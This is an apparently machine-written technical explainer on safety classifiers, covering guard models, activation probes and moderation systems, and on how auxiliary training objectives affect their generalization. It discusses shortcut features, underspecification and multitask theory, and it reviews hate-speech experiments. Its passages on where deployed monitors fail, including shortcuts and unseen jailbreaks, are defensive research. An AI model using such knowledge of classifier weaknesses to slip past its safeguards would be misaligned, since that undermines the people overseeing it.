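# Auxiliary training objectives for safety classifiers: effects on generalization

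## Safety classifiers, shortcuts and auxiliary objectives

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text, or the internal activity of another model, as harmful, false or deceptive. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use safety classifiers to screen user messages and model responses. Developers train a classifier on a limited set of labelled examples, and it often does much worse in use, when the text differs from those examples in topic, length, format or language. Some remedies add an auxiliary objective, which is an extra task the classifier learns during training, such as predicting the category of the harm or the words that justify the label. The extra task is meant to change which features of the text the classifier relies on.

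### Guard models, probes and reward models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to label prompts, responses or agent logs as safe or unsafe. Some guards, like the one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), score the user's prompt before the main model responds. Others score the response. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reads a short policy statement, the prompt and the response. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70.

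As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token and in each layer. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these activations while the language model's weights stay fixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a learned set of weights, averages the results over the prompt and turns the average into a probability. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price.

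A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for better responses. To create the training data, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The model is then trained to score the preferred response higher. Developers mostly use reward models to train other language models, but when the preferences concern harm or honesty, the number also works as a safety score.

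Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a deployed system that combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The probe screens all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. The classifier then scores the escalated conversation, and the two verdicts together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead.

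Most of these classifiers consist of an encoder, which turns text into features, and a head, a small output layer that turns the features into one prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has one pretrained language model as its encoder and eight heads. Five heads cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three cover especially severe subcategories. With a probe, the monitored model is the encoder, and training changes only the head.

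Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Early versions of the OpenAI classifier scored the text "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although the phrase contains no insult or threat. Markov and colleagues attributed the error to bias in the training data. Such a bias can arise when a phrase appears mostly in undesired content. The classifier also tended to score "all immigrants." as hate, and 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were undesired content. A rule that flags the phrase and ignores the rest of the sentence would classify 17 of the 21 correctly. Testers also found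 high hate scores for text containing the "#" character, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

Shortcut features, such as a group's name or a hash sign, predict the label in the training data but not in deployment. Core features, such as a threat aimed at a group, predict the label in all the settings of interest. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, suggest that group names may become shortcuts in toxicity data because some ethnic groups are frequent victims of harassment. They also point out that ordinary testing misses the problem because developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set. The same correlation holds there, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut still scores well.

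Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules would also work on a random test set from the same source, so accuracy on that set can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Test data that differ from the training data in this way, or in source, format or topic, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

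This situation is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices then determine which one it returns. The researchers retrained models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, and the models differed on tests built to probe particular behaviours. Kramár and colleagues also found large differences between seeds in their Gemini probes, and trained many in order to pick a good one.

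D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a second problem, in which the shortcut does improve accuracy on the training distribution. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the picture of the lesion may have lacked, so the most accurate model for those pictures had to use them. The "all immigrants." case could be either problem. If the other words in the 21 examples are enough to determine every label, the phrase adds no information and the problem is underspecified.

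Guard models also learn shortcuts. In the main training set for HaloGuard 2.0, about 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so a guard could score well by relying mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, one safe response and one response that turns harmful partway through. The first version of the guard flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It may have missed some unsafe responses because its training data contained few that turn harmful partway through. That would not as easily explain why the first alarm on the unsafe responses came a median of 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

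Choosing between classifiers by their held-out scores is therefore risky. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that validation on the training distribution does not reliably pick a model for out-of-distribution use. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, for example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made safety classifiers by retraining only the last layers of a large model. These had clearly worse validation loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

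### Measures

Standard measures of a safety classifier's performance include precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The released HaloGuard 2.0 has a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 80.5% on six pooled benchmarks, so its F1 is about 82%.

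F1 depends on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A classifier can rank well and still have a badly placed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard had the highest average area under the precision-recall curve, a related ranking measure, but a newer guard had a higher F1 on two prompt benchmarks. AUROC can also hide how well a classifier performs when it is allowed to flag only a tiny share of harmless traffic, which matters most in deployment. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues measured their classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

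Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. A bin with average confidence of about 90% and accuracy of 70% has a gap of about 0.2.

### The auxiliary objective

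The main objective is the loss on the label that the classifier will predict in use. An auxiliary objective is a second loss that developers add during training:

L = L_main + λ·L_aux

The auxiliary weight λ sets how much the second loss counts. The idea that learning one task can help a network learn another goes back to Rich Caruana's work on multitask learning in the 1990s. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a sum of this form with λ = 0.01. Their auxiliary term came from an extra head that learned to distinguish public datasets from OpenAI's own traffic. Meanwhile, training pushed the encoder towards features that looked similar in both.

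The formula shows how an auxiliary loss could help with underspecification. If a shortcut rule and a core-feature rule fit the training labels equally well, their main losses are equal, so for any λ above zero the rule with the lower auxiliary loss has the lower total loss. If the shortcut's main loss is lower by Δ and the core-feature rule's auxiliary loss is lower by δ, the core-feature rule has the lower total loss only when λ is greater than Δ/δ. This is only a rough guide, because real training does not find exact minima. The core-feature rule must also have the lower auxiliary loss, which the formula does not guarantee.

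The second loss also has to act on weights that the main prediction uses. Adding a second linear head to a linear probe does not change the first head, because the encoder is frozen and the heads share no trainable weights.

Whether a loss is auxiliary depends on what the developer wants from the finished model. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a single encoder that predicts safety, harm category, jailbreak strategy and whether a response is a refusal. All four are main objectives for a developer who needs every output, but the last three are auxiliary for one who only wants the safety label.

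### Four things that are easy to confuse with it

More training data can fix the same errors without a new loss term. To correct the "black women." problem, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot with either a demographic group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a safe one. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, generated new training data from them and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Auxiliary objectives would need large gains to match these results, and a fair experiment has to hold the data constant.

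Reweighting the main loss changes how much each prediction counts, but the target stays the same. The probe loss in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a system for blocking jailbreaks, is a good example because it looks elaborate enough to pass for an auxiliary objective. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wanted a probe that gives a verdict at every token, but they had only one label y for each whole conversation. At each position t they average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens to get z_t, and then minimise

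L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

Here BCE is cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label, σ turns a raw score into a probability, and the temperature τ controls how unevenly the weights are spread across positions. With τ = 1, the value they used, a position that the probe scores as 95% likely to be harmful gets 361 times the weight of one it scores at 5%.

The weights are uneven because two conversations can share a harmless opening and then diverge, with only one becoming harmful. Plain cross-entropy labels the shared opening "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, which pushes the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. Under the weighted loss, low scores on the opening add almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a lot. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, probes with both the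 weighting and the averaging let the fewest attacks through, and probes with neither let the most through. But y is the only target in the formula, so the method reweights the loss without adding an auxiliary objective. The λ in HaloGuard 2.0's loss doesn't indicate an auxiliary objective either, because it multiplies the weight of tokens near the point where a response turns harmful, which is also reweighting.

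Nearly every guard model starts from a network pretrained to predict text and inherits useful features from it. The pretraining loss no longer applies once fine-tuning begins, so the encoder can drift away from those features. An auxiliary loss, by contrast, applies alongside the main loss throughout fine-tuning.

A classifier that reasons at test time, such as the guard model OmniGuard, writes out an analysis before it gives a label. This takes extra computation on every input. A developer can usually discard an auxiliary head after training, so it adds no computation when the classifier is in use. The two methods can overlap, since a model trained to write explanations may also write them in use. An experiment on such a model has to separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing explanations at test time.

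### The five kinds of auxiliary objective

The simplest auxiliary objective trains the classifier to predict related labels, such as the emotion a text expresses, the group it targets or the type of harm. Another keeps the language-modelling loss during classifier training, so the model continues learning to predict the next token, as Anthropic did for its original Constitutional Classifiers. Classifiers can also be trained to explain their labels, either in free text or by marking the words that justify them. Agreement losses train a classifier to produce the same answer, or the same features, when the format or source of a text changes but its meaning does not. Consistency losses for falsehood detectors use logical relations between statements. For example, they can penalise a detector for scoring both a claim and its negation as true.

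## How an auxiliary loss changes what a classifier learns

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. In a classifier with two heads, each head gets a gradient only from its own loss. The encoder's weights, θ, get a gradient from both:

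g = g_main + λ·g_aux

An auxiliary head affects the main prediction only by changing the encoder's features. The size of this effect depends on both the loss weight λ and the size of the auxiliary gradient. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better*, note that the gradients of different tasks can range in size from 0.1 to over 100. The same λ can therefore make one auxiliary task negligible and let another dominate the update.

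A small λ also slows the auxiliary head's learning, and a badly trained head may give the encoder little useful training signal. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, an earlier method gave depth estimation a tenth of the main task's weight. Its model did worse on both tasks than the one Li and colleagues trained more evenly, although the methods also differed in other ways.

### Shared features

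Rich Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) contains the classic experiments on extra tasks. In one of them, small networks learned to steer a simulated car from a single row of 32 pixels. Some networks had only a steering output, while others had eight more, for features such as the position of the road's edges and the brightness of its centre line. All nine outputs shared one hidden layer. With the same training images, the nine-output networks had 16% less steering error than the best single-output networks and 28% less than the average one.

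Caruana found that networks trained only to steer often ignored lane markings, which are small, sometimes missing and variable in appearance. Adding auxiliary outputs made the hidden layer represent the markings, which the steering output could then use. Safety classifiers may face a similar problem. A threat can take many forms and fill only a few words of a long message, while a group's name is the same string every time. An auxiliary label for "contains a threat" would directly train the encoder to represent the threat.

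Extra outputs could also help even when their labels are unrelated to the main task. Gradients from an unrelated task act as noise, which sometimes improves generalization, and more outputs mean larger updates to the shared layer. Caruana tested for this by shuffling the extra labels among the training examples, which keeps the distribution of each label but destroys its relation to the input. The benefit disappeared on all three of his problems. He also compared networks of many sizes, because shuffled tasks still use up capacity. The shuffle test needs only one more training run and would work just as well for a guard model with a harm-category head.

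His third problem was to pick out low-risk patients among 14,199 people in hospital with pneumonia. Lab results would have been useful inputs, but doctors don't have them when they decide whether to admit someone, so he trained the network to predict them as extra outputs. Errors fell by about 6% to 7% when the network had to pick the safest 30%, 40% or 50% of patients. Predicting the lab results first and feeding the predictions in as inputs did not help as much. Harm categories and written explanations are like these lab results, since annotators can supply them for the training set but nobody has them when a new message arrives.

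Each of these experiments took its training and test data from the same simulator, robot or patient database. The results show that related labels can improve accuracy on data like the training data, but the experiments didn't test whether the learned features work on data from other sources.

### Fewer examples and less noise

Learning theory gives one reason for such gains. Jonathan Baxter's *Learning Internal Representations* (1995) proved that a learner training on n related tasks together needs at most O(a + b/n) examples per task, compared with O(a + b) when it learns each task alone. Here a measures how hard it is to learn a task once the right features are known, and b measures how hard it is to find those features. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) applied this to neural networks with k features computed by W weights, for which the bound is O(k + W/n). With k =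 100 and W = 10,000, going from one task to four reduces k + W/n from 10,100 to 2,600.

Baxter's theory overstates what a developer gains by adding labels to an existing dataset. Caruana pointed out that the theory assumes separate examples for every task, whereas extra labels usually belong to the same examples. Giving each of a thousand messages four labels, for instance, doesn't add any messages. The theory's bounds also apply to new data from the same distribution, and they are only upper limits. They were loose enough that Caruana could construct problems where adding tasks made performance worse without violating them.

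Extra labels on the same examples can reduce the effect of label noise. If two labels depend on the same feature and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel as the encoder learns that feature. Caruana called this statistical data amplification. Independence is doubtful when one annotator decides that a message is unsafe and then picks a harm category to match, because if the verdict is wrong, the category is probably wrong too.

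*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) calculates how much an auxiliary task can help in a simple case. It uses a teacher-student setup, in which one network (the teacher) generates labels and another (the student) learns to reproduce them. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the student gets a new one at every step. Both networks have a hidden layer of the same size and two outputs, one main and one auxiliary. Both labels have independent noise with variance σ². In the simplest version, the networks are linear and the student starts with the teacher's output weights, which stay fixed, so it learns only the hidden layer.

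The learning rate μ sets the size of each step. If it stays constant, the student never settles exactly on the teacher's weights, because the label noise keeps pushing it away. Without an auxiliary task, its average error ends up at a value ε₀ that is proportional to μσ². With an auxiliary task, for small μ and output weights of equal overall size, the error is approximately

ε_main = ε₀ · [1 − ρ² · λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)]

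where ρ is the correlation between the output weights of the two tasks. The best λ is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the value of ρ. At that weight, the auxiliary task cuts the error by 17% if the tasks are identical (ρ = 1) and by 4% if ρ = 0.5. At λ = 1 there is no gain at all, and above 1 the auxiliary task makes the main error worse.

The case of identical tasks explains these numbers. Averaging the two labels multiplies the noise variance by (1 + λ²)/(1 + λ)², but the second loss also raises the effective learning rate from μ to μ(1 + λ). At λ = 1, the noise variance halves and the effective learning rate doubles, so the error is the same as without the second loss.

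If the noise levels differ, the best weight depends on δ, the standard deviation of the auxiliary noise divided by that of the main noise:

λ* = √(1 + 1/δ²) − 1

In this model, the relative noise of the labels determines the best weight. An auxiliary label with half the noise of the main label should get a weight of about 1.24, and one with twice the noise should get about 0.12. The correlation between the tasks determines how much the auxiliary task can help. A second auxiliary task doubles the gain if it is as correlated with the main task as the first one is, but uncorrelated with the first.

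For nonlinear networks, Milanesio and colleagues found the same zero gain at λ = 1, but the best weight varied from network to network. The auxiliary task had a larger benefit in helping networks reach the teacher's solution. Training reached it from 825 of 900 combinations of teacher and starting weights with an auxiliary task, but from only 457 without one. In the 1990s, Caruana had seen something similar with pairs of tasks that each had two possible solutions, one of which they shared. Networks trained on both tasks usually found the shared solution.

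The 17% improvement is smaller than what developers can get by halving the learning rate, which halves the error because ε₀ is proportional to the rate. Developers commonly lower the rate towards the end of training anyway. The theory also assumes a realizable target, meaning that the student can match the teacher exactly. Since one set of hidden weights is perfect for both tasks, the auxiliary loss never changes the solution that training approaches. The test inputs come from the training distribution, so a shortcut that fails under distribution shift would go undetected. For these reasons, √2 − 1 is not a sensible default weight for a safety classifier.

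### Competition for capacity

Tasks that share an encoder may also compete for space in it. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyses linear networks in which k tasks share a layer of r features. Each task needs only one feature, its own best predictor. If r is at least k, the layer has room for every task's predictor and each head can ignore the others, so training the tasks together need not change any of the predictors. If r is smaller than k, the tasks may have to compromise on features, which can help or hurt the main task.

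The effect of an auxiliary loss depends on the data as well as the tasks. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues paired a target task with a second task whose correct weights were almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.96). The second task helped when the inputs of both tasks varied most in the same directions. When the inputs varied most in different directions, the second task hurt performance on the target task until the second task had enough examples. Training on an auxiliary dataset of forum comments could similarly hurt a classifier for chat logs, even if "toxic" means nearly the same thing in both.

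Caruana's experience seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result about large shared layers. His multi-task networks beat single-task ones even when the multi-task network was larger than all the single-task networks combined, and they often did worse when the shared layer was too small. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues describe the exact minimum of the loss in a linear model, while Caruana trained nonlinear networks and stopped early to avoid overfitting. In such networks, the auxiliary task can affect which features form first, even when the network has enough capacity for all of them. A guard model with billions of weights has ample capacity, so an auxiliary loss probably changes it mainly by altering which of many possible solutions training reaches.

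### The gradient-alignment condition

Whether an auxiliary task helps at a given moment in training depends partly on the angle between the two gradients. Suppose the encoder takes one small step of size η on the auxiliary loss alone. To a first approximation, the main loss becomes

L_main(θ − η·g_aux) ≈ L_main(θ) − η·(g_main · g_aux)

A small enough step on the auxiliary loss lowers the main loss if the inner product of their gradients, g_main · g_aux, is positive, meaning the gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. If the inner product is negative, the step raises the main loss. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses this condition to decide when to use an auxiliary loss.

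In ordinary training, each step follows both gradients at once, and the main loss changes by about

−η·(‖g_main‖² + λ·g_main · g_aux)

A conflicting auxiliary gradient therefore slows learning on the main task at first, and raises the main loss only if λ is large enough for the second term to outweigh the first. The same inner product appears in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026), which analyses joint training for models that predict both actions and video.

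The alignment between the main and auxiliary gradients can change during training. Du and colleagues give the example of a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². At θ = −20, increasing θ reduces both losses, so the auxiliary loss helps. At θ = 5, increasing θ reduces the main loss but raises the auxiliary loss, so the auxiliary loss hinders the main task. In their tests on photographs, the gradients were better aligned when the two tasks were to recognise similar kinds of sailing boat than when the tasks were unrelated, such as recognising traffic lights and pythons. Training on the unrelated pairs with equally weighted losses reduced accuracy on the main task.

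The condition describes only one small step. Du and colleagues warn that a negative inner product at one step does not prove that the auxiliary loss will slow training overall, since a temporary rise in the main loss can lead to better features later. Perfect alignment isn't especially useful, because it only acts like a higher learning rate.

A more serious limitation for safety classifiers is that the main loss in the formula is the training loss, which a classifier can also lower by learning a shortcut. Good alignment is therefore not evidence that the auxiliary loss helps out of distribution.

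### Auxiliary heads on frozen activations

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe with weights w and an auxiliary head with weights v on the same frozen activations x:

L = L_main(w·x, y) + λ·L_aux(v·x, z)

The second term does not contain w, so the gradient for w is the same as without the auxiliary task. If the starting weights and the order of the examples are also the same, the main probe ends up with the same weights and gives the same scores, whatever z and λ are. The only exceptions are training settings that link the two heads, such as limiting the size of the combined gradient or stopping training based on the total loss.

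Baxter's bound of O(k + W/n) examples per task leads to the same conclusion. With no feature map to learn, W is zero and the bound becomes O(k), so, as Baxter notes, extra tasks no longer reduce the number of examples each task needs.

A developer can let the auxiliary task affect the main one by putting a trainable layer between the activations and the two heads. By Wu and colleagues' argument, a linear layer with two or more features may still leave the best main predictor unchanged, so the layer should be narrower or nonlinear. A developer can also apply an auxiliary loss to the main score itself. Caruana mentions an early example by Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who added error terms for a network's main output to make it satisfy known properties, such as symmetry. A penalty for scoring both a claim and its negation as true also acts on the main score, so it can change a probe even though the activations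 are frozen.

### An example with one core feature and one shortcut

A small example shows how an auxiliary loss can remove or create a shortcut. Suppose the label y is +1 for harmful messages and −1 for harmless ones, with equal numbers of each. The classifier sees two features, which are also +1 or −1. The core feature c, which might indicate whether the message contains a threat, matches the label 90% of the time. The shortcut s, which might indicate whether the message names a particular group, matches the label 95% of the time in the training data. Given the label, the errors of c and s are independent.

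The classifier computes one score, h = a·c + b·s, and flags the message if h is positive. With squared error, the main loss is the average of (y − h)². The averages needed to minimise it are 0.8 for c·y, 0.9 for s·y and 0.72 for c·s, so the best weights satisfy

a + 0.72b = 0.8 and 0.72a + b = 0.9

The solution is a ≈ 0.32 and b ≈ 0.67. Since b is larger, s determines the sign of h whenever the two features disagree. The classifier is 95% accurate in training. If the shortcut reverses in deployment, so that s matches the label only 5% of the time, accuracy falls to 5%.

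Now add an auxiliary task that uses the same score to predict c, so that z = c:

L = (y − h)² + λ(z − h)²

The best score for the auxiliary task alone is c itself, with weights 1 and 0. The combined solution is a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

a = (0.32 + λ)/(1 + λ) and b = 0.67/(1 + λ)

Once λ exceeds about 0.36, a is larger than b and the decision follows c. Accuracy is then 90% both in training and after the shortcut reverses. The auxiliary task thus lowers accuracy by five percentage points on familiar data and raises it by 85 on the shifted data.

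The same method makes the classifier worse if the developer picks the wrong target. Suppose c now matches the label 95% of the time and s matches it 90% of the time. Training on the main loss alone produces a sound classifier that follows c. If the auxiliary target is s, the same λ of 0.36 is enough to make the classifier follow the shortcut s instead. The table gives the results for λ = 0.5.

| Reliability in training | Auxiliary target | a | b | Training accuracy | Accuracy if s reverses |
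|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c 90%, s 95% | none | 0.32 | 0.67 | 95% | 5% |
| c 90%, s 95% | c | 0.54 | 0.45 | 90% | 90% |
| c 95%, s 90% | none | 0.67 | 0.32 | 95% | 95% |
| c 95%, s 90% | s | 0.45 | 0.54 | 90% | 10% |

In both cases, the auxiliary task lowers training accuracy from 95% to 90%. A developer who looked only at held-out data from the training distribution would reject both, including the helpful one.

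Gradient alignment does not distinguish c from the shortcut s either. In the first setting, with both weights starting at zero, the cosine similarity between the main and auxiliary gradients is 0.98 if the auxiliary target is c and 0.99 if it is s. The shortcut is slightly better aligned because it predicts the training labels better. Later in training, the gradient from c starts to conflict with the main gradient because moving the decision away from s raises the main loss. A method that drops conflicting auxiliary gradients would return to the main task's minimum, where the classifier follows the shortcut.

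The weight λ needed depends on how reliable the shortcut s is compared with c. If the two are equally reliable, the problem is underspecified and any λ above zero makes the classifier follow c. If s is 99% reliable and c is 90% reliable, λ must exceed about 0.83 to have the same effect.

Real auxiliary labels are rarely perfect copies of a core feature. Suppose the best score for predicting z alone is p·c + q·s. The decision in the first setting then follows c only if

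λ > (b₀ − a₀)/(p − q)

where a₀ and b₀ are the weights without the auxiliary task, and p must be greater than q. If annotators record c correctly 90% of the time and make random mistakes otherwise, p is 0.8, q is zero and the threshold rises to about 0.45. If the auxiliary label depends on the shortcut as much as on the core feature, no λ is large enough. A harm-category label could have this problem if annotators nearly always choose "hate" when a message names a group.

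The example works partly because both tasks share a single score. With two shared features and separate heads, the encoder could pass on both the core feature c and the shortcut s, and the main head could go back to relying on s. The auxiliary head would then predict c perfectly, but the main classifier would still fail when the shortcut reversed. Good performance on the auxiliary task therefore shows that the encoder contains c, but not that the main head uses it.

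### When a benefit under shift is provable

Under some conditions, auxiliary information provably does not hurt performance out of distribution. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied a linear model in which the input x determines a small set of hidden features w. Both the main label y and the auxiliary information z depend on w and on other factors unrelated to x. In the paper's method, a model first learns to predict z from x through a narrow layer, using unlabelled data from both the training and the target distributions. It then learns to predict y from that layer's features, using the labelled training data.

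They proved that the expected out-of-distribution error of this model is never higher than that of a model trained on y alone, however the distribution of inputs changes. The narrow layer recovers w and discards the other directions in x, where the ordinary model could have learned errors from its limited labelled data. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and auxiliary information that covers every shared feature. It covers learning z first and then y, not training on both with a joint loss.

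The relation between w and y must also stay the same. The theorem does not apply when the shortcut reverses in the two-feature example, because the reversal changes the relation between the features and the label. The guarantee covers a safety classifier used on unfamiliar topics or formats only if the features still indicate harm in the same way.

Xie and colleagues also tested the approach on photographs of faces and on two tasks that use satellite data, identifying land cover and cropland. Using the auxiliary information as an extra input improved accuracy on familiar data but could reduce it out of distribution. Predicting that information as an output improved out-of-distribution accuracy. A method that combined the two raised out-of-distribution accuracy on the satellite tasks by 2% to 3% over using no auxiliary information. These gains appeared only when the first step included unlabelled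 examples from the target distribution. For a safety classifier, this suggests collecting auxiliary labels on deployment traffic, even if nobody has labelled it as safe or unsafe.

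## Predicting related labels: emotion, target, harm category and stance

The usual way to add related labels is hard parameter sharing: one encoder with a head for each task. (In soft sharing, each task has its own encoder, and a penalty keeps the encoders' weights similar.)

The extra labels can belong to the same texts as the safety labels or to different ones. If a message has only one of the labels, the loss for the missing label is zero. This makes it easy to combine datasets, but experiments that combine them are hard to interpret. Adding a separate emotion dataset to a hate speech classifier's training adds both a second task and thousands of extra texts, and either could explain better performance on a new platform. Separating the two effects requires keeping the texts fixed and changing only the labels, but most experiments on safety classifiers change both at once.

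### Emotion

A hate-speech detector trained on tweets often does much worse on comments from Facebook or Wikipedia. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (Hong and Gauch, 2023) tests whether learning to recognise emotions narrows this gap, on the theory that the wording of hate speech varies more between platforms than the emotions behind it.

They trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on one of six hate-speech datasets and tested it on all six. They used at most 10,000 examples per dataset, balanced between hateful and harmless. The auxiliary data came from GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. The table gives F1, averaged over three random seeds, for a version of the experiment that merged these labels into six basic emotions, such as anger, disgust and fear.

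| Training set | Same dataset, hate only | Same dataset, with emotion | Other five, hate only | Other five, with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (Twitter) | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.644 | 0.664 |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 0.902 | 0.916 | 0.701 | 0.735 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.665 | 0.722 |
| Offensive Reddit | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.617 | 0.646 |
| Razavi (Usenet and others) | 0.866 | 0.871 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
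| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.551 | 0.593 |

The last two columns are means of the five individual scores, because the paper's printed averages for Founta and for Waseem and Hovy do not match the scores in their rows.

With the emotion task, average F1 on the other datasets rose for every training set, by a mean of 0.037. On the dataset used for training, it rose by only 0.007. Most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data remained. For example, the detector trained on Offensive Reddit scored 0.931 on that dataset and 0.646 on the others.

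The experiment has no control with an unrelated auxiliary task and as much text as GoEmotions, which has nearly six times as many texts as the largest balanced hate-speech set. Any large second dataset might have helped. The gains averaged only 0.019 when the test set was Offensive Reddit, about half the overall figure, although they should have been largest there if GoEmotions had helped simply by exposing the encoder to Reddit writing. The extra data could still have helped more generally, for instance by reducing overfitting.

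The choice of emotion labels made little difference. Hong and Gauch concluded that six emotions gave more consistent gains than the full set, but with BERT the full set did better for two of the six training sets.

They repeated the experiment with fBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on offensive language, and average F1 on the other datasets again rose for every training set. But these results are less reliable. For Waseem and Hovy, the paper prints a baseline average of 0.526, while the five scores in that row average about 0.59, so the true gain is about 0.05, not 0.11. The baselines trained on Kumar and Kaggle also have identical scores on three test sets, which looks like a copying error.

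Pretraining on offensive text sometimes helped as much as the emotion task. When trained on Razavi, fBERT without emotion data averaged 0.783 on the other datasets, compared with 0.757 for BERT with the emotion task. BERT with the emotion task did better when the training set was Founta or Offensive Reddit.

### Different definitions of hate

Hate-speech datasets define hate differently. One separates racism from sexism, another separates hate from merely offensive language, and a third, HatEval, covers only hate against immigrants and women. Merging them gives a classifier contradictory labels. *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning* (Yuan and Rizoiu, 2022) instead treats each dataset as a separate task. Its model has one BERT encoder shared across nine datasets and a separate head for each, so the heads can learn the different definitions while the encoder learns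 what the datasets have in common.

To test this on unfamiliar data, they left out one dataset at a time and trained on the other eight. The left-out dataset had no head of its own, so they froze the encoder and trained a new head to separate harmful from harmless text in the eight training datasets. They also tried a majority vote of the existing heads, which usually did slightly worse. They compared the results with those of models trained on only one dataset each, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

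A multi-task version did best on seven of the nine datasets. It beat the best single-dataset model by between 0.01 on a Reddit dataset and 0.12 on posts from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. However, the multi-task encoder was trained on eight datasets, while each single-dataset model was trained on only one. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on all eight with a single harmful-or-harmless head. That comparison is missing, so the gains may come entirely from the extra text rather than from the separate definitions.

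On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the multi-task model scored 0.38 with the new head (0.50 in a second table in the paper) and 0.40 with the majority vote, while the best single-dataset model scored 0.60. Labelling every tweet harmless would score about 0.40. Yuan and Rizoiu attribute the failure to the dataset's unusual labels, which earlier researchers had criticised. Nine users wrote all the tweets labelled racist. Learning a broad notion of hate from other datasets helps little when the target dataset uses a narrow or eccentric one.

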